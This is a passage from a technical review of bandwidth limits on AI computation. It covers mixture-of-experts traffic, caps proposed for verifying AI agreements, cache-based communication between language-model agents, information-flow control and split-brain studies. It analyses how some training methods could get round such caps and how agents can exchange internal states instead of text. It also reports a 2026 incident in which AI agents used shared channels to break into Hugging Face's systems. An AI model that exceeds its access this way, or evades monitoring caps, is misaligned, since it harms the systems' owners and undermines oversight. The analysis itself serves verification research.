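F is the speed of a chip (10¹⁶ operations per second), m is the number of units inside each expert (1,536), and B is the speed of the links (900 GB per second). The calculation counts one matrix multiplication per expert, but experts of this kind perform three, so a ratio of about 3 is probably more realistic. Even at that ratio, communication over some of the fastest links available takes longer than computing.

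Other estimates vary widely. *Breaking Routing and Inter-Device Dependencies in Mixture-of-Experts* (Zarka, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which communication took nearly half the running time of several popular models. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulates 192 ways of running Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, and finds that communication takes 89% of the time on average. By contrast, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that communication takes less time than computing in each of that model's expert layers. These figures can all be right, because the share depends on the chips, the links and how engineers schedule the work.

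### Keeping each token on four machines

DeepSeek designed V3 around the slowed links of its H800 chips. Inside a server, or node, each chip could send 200 GB per second instead of 450, and between nodes it could send only 50. After overheads, the practical speeds were about 160 and 40 GB per second, so sending a token to another node took about four times as long as sending it to a chip in the same node.

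Zhao and colleagues describe a set-up with eight nodes of eight chips. Each chip holds four experts, which makes 32 per node and 256 in total. Each token goes to eight of these and to one shared expert that every token uses. Let t be the time it takes to send one token to one node. If the eight experts are on eight different nodes, sending the token to all of them takes 8t. If several are on the same node, the chip can send the token there once, and the faster links inside the node can copy it to the right chips. Sending a token whose experts are on M nodes therefore takes Mt. DeepSeek made the router choose all eight experts from at most four nodes, so no token takes longer than 4t.

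Limiting each token to four nodes halves the worst case, but the average saving is probably smaller. If a router picked experts at random, a token's eight experts would be on eight different nodes less than once in 300 tokens, and on 5.3 nodes on average. Reducing that average to 4 would save about a quarter of the traffic. The limit also excludes more than four-fifths of the possible sets of eight experts, though about 70 trillion remain.

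DeepSeek tested the limit on small models and then trained the full-size V3 in a single run, so there is no full-size version with unrestricted routing to compare it with. V3's success shows that a strong model can work under the limit, but not how much the limit reduced its accuracy. In V4, DeepSeek removed the limit and changed how it divides work among chips. The chips now process the experts in small groups, so they can compute on one group while the data for another is in transit. DeepSeek may have seen the limit as a concession to slow links, but its removal doesn't show that the limit had made V3 worse.

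The developers also shortened the messages. V3's chips send activations to the experts at 8 bits each, which halves that part of the traffic, but return the outputs at 16 bits to protect accuracy. Zhao and colleagues tried a logarithmic number format for these outputs. In tests on models with about 7 billion weights, 10 bits worked about as well as 16. They abandoned the format because encoding and decoding the numbers could add 50% to 100% overhead on existing chips.

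### Sending a shorter list

LatentMoE reduces d, the length of the list that each token sends. Before dispatch, the token's chip multiplies the activations by a table, W↓, that turns 4,096 numbers into 1,024. The experts work entirely on these shorter lists. After the combine step, a second table, W↑, expands the result to 4,096 numbers again:

y = W↑(g₁E₁(W↓x) + … + gₖEₖ(W↓x))

The router and the shared experts still use the full list because they add little to the traffic. Training sets the values in both tables, so the model learns which information to keep.

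Experts with shorter inputs have a quarter as many weights, so a model of the same size can have four times as many experts. Elango and colleagues tested two versions. The first sends each token to as many experts as before, which cuts traffic to a quarter. The second, which they recommend, sends each token to nearly four times as many experts, so traffic falls only slightly. The table shows results for models with about 73 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens. The number of experts per token in the last column comes from NVIDIA (2025), which repeats the accuracy results.

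| | Standard design | Economical version | Recommended version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts per layer | 128 | 512 | 512 |
| Experts per token | 6 | 6 | 22 |
| Numbers sent per token, per layer | 24,576 | 6,144 | 22,528 |
| Weights used per token | 8.1 billion | 5.9 billion | 8.0 billion |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 70.1% | 71.3% | 72.1% |
| Harder exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 48.3% | 51.3% | 52.9% |
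| Programming | 52.0% | 53.1% | 55.1% |
| Mathematics | 78.3% | 77.0% | 80.2% |
| Common sense | 81.7% | 80.8% | 82.1% |

The economical version did better than the standard design on exam questions and programming but scored about a point lower in mathematics and common sense. A separate set of models with 95 billion weights showed the same pattern. The recommended version did better on every test. Elango and colleagues attribute this partly to the number of ways to combine experts, which grows from about 5 billion when choosing 6 out of 128 to about 2 × 10³⁸ when choosing 22 out of 512.

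The list can't shrink indefinitely. In tests on models with 16 billion weights, quality held with up to fourfold compression, so Elango and colleagues went no further in the larger models. They suggest that every task needs a minimum number of independent activations, below which accuracy collapses. Even fourfold compression made the model noticeably worse when they didn't add experts to compensate.

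The extra multiplications take some time. On two H100 chips, the recommended version ran between 12% slower and 4% faster than the standard design, depending on how many requests the chips handled at once.

Developers have used LatentMoE mainly to build better models, without reducing traffic much. NVIDIA adopted the recommended version for its larger Nemotron 3 models, including the one that *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes. Kimi K3 uses a variant that halves the list from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 and sends each token to 16 of 896 experts. It therefore sends 57,344 numbers per token in each layer, as many as if it sent the full list to eight experts.

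### Hiding the traffic

Zarka and colleagues kept the messages the same size but changed when the chips need them. In a standard model, a chip waits for the experts' outputs, adds them to the token's activations, runs attention, chooses the next experts and only then sends the token out again. In their design, BRAID-MoE, attention and the router use the activations from before the latest expert outputs arrived, but the experts still receive activations that include those outputs. The chips can therefore collect one layer's expert outputs and immediately send out the next layer's inputs while they compute attention.

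The slightly outdated information did little harm. BRAID-MoE raised the loss from 2.744 to 2.771 (1.0%) in models with 0.4 billion weights, and from 2.345 to 2.356 (0.5%) in models with 2.5 billion. Converting a finished model was harder. After the researchers converted half the layers of OLMoE, a small chatbot, its average score on nine tests fell from 74.6% to 60.2%. A short period of further training raised it to 70.2%.

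The researchers measured speed on a rearranged version of Qwen3-30B. With the experts on four chips in one node, the model read prompts 1.17 times as fast as before and wrote answers 1.18 times as fast. With eight chips across two nodes, the figures were 1.18 and 1.28. The largest speedups in any test were 1.29 times for reading and 1.37 times for writing. They didn't retrain this model, so these tests can't show how accurate it would be at the higher speeds.

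Across two nodes, the chips finished the available computing before the messages arrived. While the model was generating text, only 6% of the time spent on dispatch overlapped with computing. Any method that hides traffic behind computing can at most double the speed, and only when the two take equally long. When communication takes nine times as long as computing, overlap cuts the total time by only 10%. Hiding traffic therefore helps when links are slightly too slow but does little under a tight cap.

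### Experts that hardly communicate

An earlier design cut communication much further. *No Need to Talk* (Filippova, Katharopoulos and colleagues, 2024) introduced SmallTalk LM, in which each expert is a complete language model. A single expert handles a whole text, so the experts don't have to exchange anything while they work.

The difficulty is deciding which expert should get which text. Filippova and colleagues gave each expert its own router, a small model with 4.4 million weights. Each text goes to the expert whose router best predicts its first 256 tokens. The routers start with random texts, then alternate between training on their texts and sorting a new batch, so each gradually specialises. A balancing rule gives every expert an equal share of the training texts. Once the routers have sorted all the training data, each expert trains alone on its share.

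During training, the companions exchange scores about 100 times, each sending less than 6 MB per exchange. Each companion gives every 1,024-token sequence a two-byte score, so sorting 2 trillion tokens of training text would add about 4 GB per companion. Each companion's total is less than the size of two 16-bit gradients for an expert with 1.3 billion weights, whereas data-parallel training sends one gradient at every step. At 1 MB per second, a site could send its scores in about 75 minutes and receive those of 31 other sites in less than two days.

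Filippova and colleagues compared mixtures of up to 32 such experts with a single dense model the size of one expert, trained on the same total amount of text. The mixtures lowered perplexity by as much as almost 18%, with less than 1% more training compute. The largest mixture scored 1 to 3 percentage points higher than the dense model on four of five benchmarks. It was still better than the dense model when the companions saw only the first 32 tokens of a text.

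The comparison favours the mixture in one respect, because its 32 experts together hold about 42 billion weights, while the dense model has 1.3 billion. A comparison with a standard mixture-of-experts model of the same total size would show how much the lack of communication between experts reduces performance. A standard model can use different experts for different tokens and at different layers, but SmallTalk LM assigns the whole text to one expert based on its opening. A text about the chemistry of medieval paint, for example, might benefit from both a chemistry expert and an art history expert.

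The leading open models that followed didn't adopt this approach. DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron 3 Super all route individual tokens at each expert layer, despite the traffic this creates. Their developers had fast links and little reason to give up that flexibility, so their choice is weak evidence of what a developer would do under a cap.

### Why more experts can't make up for a narrow model

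In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) used communication complexity to prove that adding experts does not remove one kind of limit. Suppose a model reads a list of direct flights and must determine whether someone can fly from city A to city B with exactly one stop. This is a form of set disjointness, because such a route exists only if at least one city has both a direct flight from A and a direct flight to B.

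The theorem covers a transformer with a single layer. Let V be the number of cities, N the length of the input, m the model's width (the number of activations per token) and H the number of attention heads, which are separate copies of the attention mechanism. If the model always gives the right answer, then for some constant c:

m × H ≥ c × V ÷ log N

The number of experts doesn't appear, so a model that is too narrow will fail on some inputs however many experts it has. The proof turns the model into a conversation between Alice and Bob:

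1. Alice gets the flights from A, and Bob gets the flights to B.
2. Each attention head produces a weighted average of what it reads, in the form of m numbers. Alice and Bob each calculate their own part of every average.
3. Alice sends her parts to Bob. This takes about m × H numbers, with roughly log N bits each.
4. Bob completes the averages, then runs the router and the chosen expert himself to get the answer.

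This conversation solves set disjointness, so it must use a number of bits at least proportional to V. The only message is the one in step 3, so m × H × log N must also be at least proportional to V. Bob runs the router and the experts after the message arrives, so he can run any number of them without receiving another bit. For a million cities and 16-bit numbers, the heads together would have to produce roughly 62,500 numbers.

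A dense layer with one head and a width of V can solve the problem. It gives each city its own activation, and each relevant flight adds the same amount to one city's activation. A possible stop gets two contributions instead of one, which the rest of the layer can detect.

Jelassi and colleagues use these two results to compare dense models and mixtures with the same total number of weights. The number of weights grows with the square of the width, so a mixture with 64 experts can be only about an eighth as wide as the dense model. With enough experts, the mixture becomes too narrow for a problem the dense model can solve. But the narrower model needs far less computation per token. The theorem is no reason to prefer a dense model over a mixture of the same width, because adding experts never makes the flight problem harder.

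The proof doesn't rule out the savings in LatentMoE or DeepSeek-V3 either. The narrow channel in the proof is attention, which gathers information from the rest of the text. LatentMoE shortens the list only after attention has done this, and the rest of the model keeps its full width. The proof also doesn't cover models that pass information along in stages through many layers, or language models that write down intermediate steps.

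Memorising is different, because the router can spread the inputs evenly across the experts, so each expert has to memorise only its own share. Jelassi and colleagues prove that a one-layer mixture of width m can memorise yes-or-no labels for n random inputs using about √(nm) weights per input, whereas a dense model needs about n. For 100 million inputs and a width of 1,000, that is about 300,000 weights instead of 100 million, ignoring logarithmic factors.

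### From theorems to trained models

Jelassi and colleagues found similar results in 12-layer models. In one test, models memorised phone books of 100,000 to 3 million entries. Mixtures did as well as dense models with the same total number of weights, even when each token used only 2 of 64 experts. One mixture that used 42 million weights per token memorised more than a dense model with ten times as many. In a second test, models had to find the shortest path between two points in a network of 50 points. Making the models wider consistently improved their results, but adding experts did not.

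The researchers then trained models with up to 2.1 billion weights on ordinary text or mathematics. Mixtures again matched dense models of the same total size on questions about facts, but did worse than those models on mathematics and common sense.

*MoRE* (2026) supports the finding about memory. Its new kind of expert layer memorises more phone-book entries than a standard one with the same amount of computation per token.

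In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on 125 billion tokens. Adding experts steadily improved scores on trivia questions. On school mathematics problems, scores rose and then fell as experts were added, even though loss on the training text kept falling. Neither reinforcement learning nor extra computation during answering removed this pattern.

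Nakamura and colleagues found that reasoning depends on how much computing the model does per token, and that it works best with about 20 tokens of training text per weight. They don't attribute their results to a shortage of width. Adding experts increases the number of weights, so a fixed amount of text provides fewer tokens per weight. Changes to the learning rate and the starting weights affected reasoning in a similar way. This suggests that the models had learned the wrong things from too little text. If so, more text should help, but it would not remove the communication bound.

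The results for LatentMoE fit the same pattern. One version had four times as many experts as the standard design but did less computing per token. It scored higher than the standard design on exam questions but lower in mathematics. When Elango and colleagues restored the computing by using more experts per token, the mathematics score rose above the standard design's.

The distinction between memorisation and reasoning is also unclear. Jelassi and colleagues count HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation, as common-sense reasoning, while Nakamura and colleagues count it as memorisation and found that scores on it kept improving with more experts. Both groups used models far smaller than Kimi K3, which uses less than 2% of its experts for each token, so their results may not hold for models of that size.

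### What a tight cap would still prevent

The designs that keep routing every token save far too little to work under the caps that researchers have proposed for verifying AI agreements. In DeepSeek-V3, each activation takes one byte on the way to an expert and two on the way back. With up to four nodes per token, 61 layers and 7,000 activations, generating one token can move this much data between nodes:

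4 × 61 × 7,000 × 3 bytes ≈ 5.1 MB

Over a 1 MB per second link, that would take about five seconds per token, or 1.3 seconds with fourfold compression. The theoretical limit on DeepSeek's own network was 67 tokens per second. But a cap would cause this delay only if the experts were on different sides of the link. Scher and Thiergart's groups of 128 chips could each hold a model of this size, so its routing traffic would never cross the link.

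SmallTalk LM is harder to stop with a cap because it needs so little communication. One site would have to train the dense model on all 2 trillion tokens. If 32 sites of the same size each trained one expert on 1/32 of the text, they could finish in about 1/32 of the time and get a better result. A cap of 1 MB per second would add only days. The method doesn't let the sites train a larger dense model than one of them could train alone, and Filippova and colleagues tested experts of at most 1.3 billion weights. If it works as well for experts hundreds of times larger, a cap between sites would do little to stop them from combining their computing power in this way.

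## Whether agents do better with a wider channel

Researchers have tried both widening and narrowing the channel between language-model agents. If limited bandwidth holds a team of agents back, the team should do better with a wider channel and worse with a narrower one.

Agents usually send each other text, and a token from a vocabulary of about 131,000 carries at most 17 bits. In a model with 8,192 activations per token, stored at 16 bits each, the internal state behind that token takes up 131,072 bits, about 7,700 times as much. A link of 1 MB per second could therefore carry 470,000 tokens of text per second, but only 61 of these states.

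Much of a state may be redundant, so the useful difference is probably smaller. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* that expressing one internal state as text without loss would take 236 tokens for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights and 471 for one with 14 billion. These figures depend on an assumption about how models represent ideas, and correspond to about 1.6 useful bits per number in the state instead of 16.

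In most of the experiments, one agent passes its model's cache to another. For each token a transformer reads, every layer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which attention uses when the model writes later tokens. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) describes this cache as highly redundant. According to *KVMARK* (2026), Li and colleagues passed caches between agents, keeping only 10% to 20% of the token positions. The shortened caches matched or outperformed the full ones on several benchmarks.

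### Sending caches instead of text

Zou and colleagues built LatentMAS, a system in which agents never write text to each other. Each agent feeds its last internal state back in as its next input, typically for 40 to 80 steps, then passes its whole cache to the next agent. Only the final agent writes an answer. The table shows results for a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver working in sequence, all copies of the 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model.

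| Test | One agent | Text team | Cache team | Text team's time | Cache team's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 83.7% | 93.8% | 95.2% | 3,729 s | 1,952 s |
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 64.7% | 80.3% | 80.7% | 4,142 s | 1,420 s |
| Hard science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 92.6% | 95.9% | 95.6% | 5,125 s | 1,136 s |
| Programming (MBPP+) | 68.5% | 72.8% | 75.7% | 8,728 s | 2,400 s |
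| Programming (HumanEval+) | 76.8% | 81.1% | 86.5% | 4,062 s | 1,285 s |

Across nine tests and three model sizes, cache teams were 2.8% more accurate than text teams when the agents worked in sequence, and 4.6% when specialists reported to a summariser. They were also about four times as fast. With the 8-billion-weight model, the cache team's 3.4-point advantage on a set of 30 competition problems was a difference of one problem.

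The researchers didn't equalise computing between the teams, but the text teams had the advantage, since they wrote several times as many tokens. The wider channel therefore saved a lot of time and improved accuracy slightly.

LatentMAS requires agents to use the same model. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) connected different models in *Cache-to-Cache* by training a third network to merge the sender's cache into the receiver's. With a receiver of 0.6 billion weights and three different senders, merging caches beat sending text by 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points on average over four multiple-choice tests. For one pair of models, an answer took 0.45 seconds instead of 1.6 because the sender no longer had to write out 80 tokens.

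The methods didn't use equal amounts of computing here either, and only the cache version had any special training. Its merging network had 478 million weights, nearly as many as the receiver, and was trained on 500,000 examples. Fu and colleagues checked how much of the gain came from having a second model. Exchanging caches with a different model added an average of 6.4 points over fine-tuning the receiver. Exchanging caches with a copy of the receiver added 4.9, about three-quarters as much, although the copy contains no information that the receiver lacks.

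### Whether the receiver uses the message

In *Draft-KV*, Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested these systems by giving the receiver a cache the sender had produced for a different question. If the receiver relied on what the sender had worked out, its accuracy should have fallen sharply.

Accuracy hardly changed when the receiver got the wrong message. On ARC-Challenge, Cache-to-Cache raised the receiver's accuracy by 15.4 points with the right message and by 15.0 with the wrong one. In five tests of Cache-to-Cache and LatentMAS, the right message never added more than 0.6 points over the wrong one. Cache-to-Cache's merging network seems to have learned to improve the receiver's own cache, whatever the sender supplied. This would also explain why better senders helped so little. As the sender grew from 0.6 to 8 billion weights, its own accuracy rose by 30 points, but the pair's rose by less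 than 4.

LatentMAS has no trained network that could have this effect. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) examined it more closely on harder mathematics problems. Messages raised the accuracy of a team of 4-billion-weight models by 15 points, but messages about other problems still raised it by 8.3, so only 6.7 points depended on the messages' content. For 8-billion-weight models, content accounted for 1.9 points of a 10-point gain, too little to distinguish from chance.

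On school mathematics, the messages lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only one point because two effects nearly cancelled out. Receiving any message lowered accuracy by about 6 points, and the right content raised it by about 5. A message the receiver produced itself worked at least as well as one from the sender. Zhang and Emu used only 40 to 100 problems per test, so their estimates are rough, but their results show that a rise in accuracy doesn't prove that information crossed the channel.

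Receivers can use internal messages under the right conditions. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) studied models that refine many tokens at once instead of writing them in order. Internal messages raised accuracy on a set of science questions from 72.6% to 80.8%, while messages about a different question lowered it to 46.8%. The receivers were clearly using the content, but this doesn't show that internal messages work better than text.

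### The same draft as text and as a cache

Wu and colleagues also ran a more direct comparison. In their own system, the sender drafts an answer and passes on the keys and values it stored while writing, which the receiver consults as a separate memory. In the text version, the receiver gets the draft in words, so the sender does the same work either way. The table shows accuracy on general-knowledge questions (MMLU-Redux) for a receiver with 0.5 billion weights.

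| Sender's size | Sender alone | Receiver alone | Draft as text | Draft as cache | Cache for another question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 45.2% | 37.5% | 42.6% | 46.1% | 36.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 61.5% | 37.5% | 60.2% | 65.1% | 36.8% |
| 4 billion | 73.8% | 37.5% | 71.2% | 76.0% | 25.8% |
| 8 billion | 75.0% | 37.5% | 72.1% | 78.0% | 36.4% |

Passing the cache worked better than passing text in 33 of 35 combinations of models and tests, by 5.9 points on average. This time the cache's content mattered, since the gains disappeared when the cache came from another question.

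With the largest sender, text alone raised the receiver's accuracy by 34.6 points, and the cache raised it by 40.6. Text, the far narrower channel, therefore provided 85% of the benefit. Some of the 6-point difference may have come from training, because the researchers trained the cache connection to produce correct answers but didn't train the receiver to use text drafts.

When Wu and colleagues split the evidence for each question between the two models, the cache beat text in all 14 combinations, by 6.4 points on average. That lead is only slightly larger than when both models saw the same question, although a wider channel ought to matter more when each model knows something the other doesn't. Extra bandwidth also doesn't help if the sender's draft is misleading. With the weakest sender, the receiver did best with no message, answering 32% of one set of questions correctly on its own,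 22% with the cache and 13% with text.

In *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026) tested whether a cache could pass on a single missing fact. The receiver, a model with 1.5 billion weights, was given a passage with the answer blanked out, and the sender was given the full passage. After the researchers trained a small adapter and let the receiver consult the sender's cache alongside its own, the receiver did as well as if it had read the full passage. Sending the passage as text would have worked too. Deng and colleagues also cite a controlled study by Wenzel (2026) in which internal messages performed as well as text but never better.

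The receiver must also be able to read what it receives. In another test, Deng and colleagues replaced keys in the receiver's cache with the most similar ones it had produced while reading other passages. The replacements were close to the originals by standard similarity measures, yet the receiver got every question wrong. Attention compares keys with one another, so a small error can direct it to the wrong token. Sharing between different model families also failed. Text avoids this problem because every language model can read it.

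### Narrowing the channel

Experiments in the other direction mostly use small neural networks that learn by trial and error to play games together. Canesse, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Communication from Policy*, introduced a system of this kind called SLIM and tested it under a range of message budgets. They define an agent's budget, β, by this rule:

σ × k × d ≤ β

Here σ is the share of the team that each agent sends to, k is the number of rounds of messages in each step of the game, and d is how many numbers each message contains. An agent with a budget of 8 could send 8 numbers to everyone once, or 8 numbers to half the team twice.

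Canesse and colleagues tested SLIM and several older systems on three games. In the first, cars that can't see one another have to cross a junction without colliding. In the second, predators with a short field of view search a grid for their prey. In the third, agents steer to separate goals without seeing their teammates. The researchers doubled the communication budget repeatedly, from 1 number to 64, and trained each system four times at each budget.

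SLIM's performance barely changed as its limit fell from 64 numbers per step to one, apart from a small drop at the junction under the tightest limits. Most of the older systems got much worse as their limits tightened, but with 64 numbers the best of them came close to SLIM, getting 96.0% of junction runs right on the medium setting compared with SLIM's 97.2%.

The difference arises because, in many older designs, an agent chooses its actions using the same list of numbers it sends as its message. Shortening the message therefore leaves the agent with less information about its own surroundings. SLIM shortens only the message and lets the agent choose its actions using the full list. Some of the apparent harm from narrow channels therefore came from the older designs rather than from teammates receiving too little information.

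SLIM agents can also store every message they receive, so information can build up over a slow channel. Removing this memory made the agents worse at searching for prey and at finding coloured shapes in an image, except at the lowest budgets in the search game. In *SANEmerg*, Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) saved bandwidth by having agents send the most useful parts of a message first. They report results up to 28% better than earlier methods with 46% less bandwidth.

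Even at the lowest budget, the agents could send one number, so the flat curve doesn't show that they could manage without communication. A single 32-bit number has over 4 billion possible values, more than enough to identify a square on a small grid, and Canesse and colleagues didn't limit the number's precision. The channel may never have been too narrow to carry what a teammate needed. The channel in *TeamGym* did become too narrow for its language-model agents, at 32 tokens per message.

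### One agent or several with the same budget

A single agent can be thought of as a team with a very wide channel, because each step of its reasoning can use the cache of every earlier step. When several agents split the same reasoning between them, each receives only the text that the others send. Comparing a single agent with a team that does the same amount of reasoning gives a rough idea of what the team loses by communicating in text.

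Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, made this comparison on questions that require linking several facts. They gave one agent a fixed number of thinking tokens and divided the same number among the agents in a team. They tried five kinds of team, including one that worked through the steps in sequence and one that debated. The table shows accuracy on two question sets with a budget of 500 thinking tokens.

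| Model | Questions | One agent | Sequential team | Debating team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | FRAMES | 24.0% | 22.3% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | MuSiQue | 25.0% | 22.6% | 22.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | FRAMES | 42.7% | 39.6% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | MuSiQue | 38.3% | 33.2% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | FRAMES | 48.7% | 49.4% | 47.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | MuSiQue | 34.0% | 28.7% | 32.9% |
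| Gemini 2.5 Pro | FRAMES | 60.0% | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MuSiQue | 39.1% | 39.1% | 43.5% |

For the two open models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, a single agent beat the sequential team by about 3 points on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better in teams, but this comparison is less reliable because a single Gemini agent tended to do much less thinking than Tran and Kiela requested. A team produced more visible reasoning because it called the model several times.

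Overall, a single agent was the best option or statistically tied with the best at every budget except 100 tokens, which was too small for useful reasoning. A wider channel could probably recover a few points for the open-model teams on these questions, though some of the gap may come from planning and combining the work.

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do at least as well as a team. An agent that sees everything could write the team's messages itself and then use them to answer, like the agent that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues used to simulate a team. Its best possible error rate is therefore no higher than the team's.

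This argument holds only if the single agent can make full use of everything it sees. Real models overlook relevant facts in long or cluttered texts, so a team that filters the text first might do better, as the divided team did in Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' lookup test. The argument also doesn't account for the time saved by working in parallel, and it doesn't apply when no single agent is allowed to see all the information.

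Other comparisons find small differences in both directions. *PACE* reports that with equal thinking tokens, teams scored 0.7 points lower than a single model on average over 96 comparisons, but higher in a third of them. These results seem to come from Tran and Kiela's own experiments, so they aren't independent support. *PACE* also compares teams with a single model that answers several times and takes the most common answer. With similar compute, debate beat this method by 1.3 points, and a design in which models combine one another's answers beat it by 2.7.

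Larger advantages for teams often come with larger token budgets. In the LatentMAS tests, the text team beat one agent by 10 points on school mathematics but wrote three times as many tokens. The cache team scored higher still while using fewer tokens than the single agent, so token counts can't explain every gain. But Zhang and Emu's results make it doubtful that the content of the messages was responsible.

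### Restricting which information flows

Designers who want to keep agents from misusing private data may care more about what the agents send each other than how much. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated a system for restricting agents that handle such data. The system marks any agent that uses a sensitive tool, such as one that reads bank records, and every agent that receives or relays the results. It never removes a mark. A security policy can then block marked agents from risky actions, such as sending email outside the company.

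This is close to what Hyland and colleagues want at the interfaces between agents, and it doesn't depend on bandwidth, because a 54-bit card number leaves the same mark as an entire database.

The drawback is that marks spread to agents that never needed the sensitive data. Suppose five agents form a ring and each can talk only to its two neighbours. If the first agent has bank data for the third, the second has to relay it and becomes marked too, so the policy may block its harmless work. If all five agents could talk directly, the second would stay unmarked.

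Gregory and colleagues simulated thousands of random tasks and used the share of tool calls that were sensitive or made by marked agents as a measure of lost usefulness. With five agents and 4 sensitive calls out of 20, this share was about 3 percentage points higher in a ring than in a network with only the direct links that the task needed, and about 5 points higher when all messages passed through a central agent. Across nine networks, the share was lower in those with more of the possible links, with a correlation of −0.96.

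Extra links helped because they avoided relays, and the simulation set no limit on how much data each link could carry. Extra links also give inspectors more to monitor. If all agents can talk directly to each other, five agents have 10 links and 20 have 190. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents reduced the losses further, but no arrangement eliminated the losses, because some agents need sensitive data to do their work. Gregory and colleagues conclude that designers also need a safe way to remove marks.

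The simulation contained no language models, and its measure of lost usefulness is only a stand-in. A real policy might let many marked calls through, or block one that the whole task depends on. The simulation also assumes that the system can see every path between agents. Gregory and colleagues mention a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents communicated through shared channels and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If agents can leave information in a shared file or memory, the marks have to follow it there, and any cap on how much the agents can exchange would have to cover that file or memory too.

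## What split brains and wiring diagrams show

Split-brain surgery is a harsher test than any of the agent experiments because it cuts the main link between two halves of a brain that used to work together. This link, the corpus callosum, is the largest bundle of nerve fibres in the brain. It joins the left and right hemispheres and contains about 250 million fibres, according to *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025). Surgeons occasionally cut some or all of it, in an operation called a callosotomy, to treat severe epilepsy when nothing else works.

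### Showing something to half a brain

Each hemisphere deals mainly with the opposite side of the body. The left hemisphere controls the right hand, receives whatever appears to the right of where the eyes are looking, and in most people also controls speech. The right hemisphere controls the left hand and receives the left side of the view. In the 1960s, Roger Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga used this arrangement to give information to one hemisphere at a time.

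*Cortical and Subcortical Interhemispheric Interactions Following Partial and Complete Callosotomy* (Funnell, Corballis and Gazzaniga, 2000) describes the method. The patient looks at a cross in the middle of a screen while a picture flashes to the left of it, too briefly for the eyes to move there. Only the right hemisphere receives the picture. After a complete callosotomy, the patient can't name the object, because no information about it has reached the hemisphere that controls speech. The patient can still point to a matching picture with the left hand. Touch works the same way. A patient holding a comb in the left hand with eyes closed can't say what it is, but will run it through their hair when asked to use it.

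The two halves also fail to combine what they receive. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who sees "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. The patient says "dog" and draws a fire with the left hand, but never reports a hot dog. Neurologists call this pattern of failures a disconnection syndrome.

### What survives a complete cut

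Most abilities survive the surgery, and once patients have recovered they seem largely unaffected outside the laboratory. In *Interhemispheric Integration*, a review of 25 years of this research, Gazzaniga (1988) reports no change in verbal IQ, the ability to form hypotheses or the speed of simple reactions. Studies of memory gave conflicting results.

Some information still crosses by routes deeper in the brain, which surgeons leave intact. In one test, people press a button as soon as they see a flash of light. When different hemispheres process the flash and control the hand, healthy people take 2 to 4 milliseconds longer, according to *Interhemispheric Integration after Callosotomy* (Westerhausen, 2022). After a complete callosotomy, the extra delay is longer, but patients can still do this simple task.

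The remaining routes seem to carry very little detail. Funnell and colleagues describe a patient whose right hemisphere saw either a 1 or a 2. The patient could say which it was, but only when there were two possible answers and the patient knew them. One bit is enough to choose between two known answers. The same patient couldn't tell whether items shown on opposite sides matched.

The cut does the most damage to tasks that draw on both hemispheres. Gazzaniga describes two patients who, before surgery, could quickly copy patterns with coloured blocks using the right hand. Afterwards, neither hand could do it well. The simplest patterns took twice as long, and the harder ones became impossible. Gazzaniga thinks the right hemisphere has the spatial skill but depends on the left to direct it. If so, neither half had the ability alone, and cutting the link removed it. But one of Bekir and colleagues'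 patients copied every pattern with either hand after a complete callosotomy, perhaps because he had practised similar exercises.

Cutting the link between the brain's hemispheres can even help when they have separate jobs. Gazzaniga cites evidence that split-brain patients can take in more visual information at once than other people, because neither hemisphere interferes with the other. *A causal role for the posterior corpus callosum in bimanual coordination* reports that when researchers temporarily numbed fibres at the back of the callosum in laboratory animals, the animals' hands became less synchronised when reaching for the same target but made fewer errors when reaching for different ones.

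### A patient with one centimetre left

Anatomists think of the callosum as arranged by the regions it connects. Fibres at the front join the front parts of the two hemispheres, and fibres at the back, in a section called the splenium, join the areas that handle vision. A partial cut should therefore remove some kinds of communication and leave others.

*Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (Santander, Bekir and colleagues, 2025) reported results that don't fit this picture. The details here come from Petrova's (2025) news article on the work, *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication*. The team examined six adults, four whose corpus callosum had been completely cut and two whose callosum had been partly cut. One of these two still had about 62% of the callosum. The other, known as BT, had lost about 90% and kept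 only a centimetre of the splenium. His surgeon had meant to cut everything but stopped because an artery was becoming congested.

The researchers scanned the patients' brains at rest, measured which regions' activity rose and fell together, and compared the results with scans of 100 healthy adults. In the four patients with complete sections, activity in one hemisphere showed little correlation with activity in the other, and networks that normally span both hemispheres were mostly confined to one. The results for the two patients with partial sections were almost the same as those for the healthy adults. This was true even of BT's networks for attention and higher-order thought, which shouldn't depend on the visual fibres he had left.

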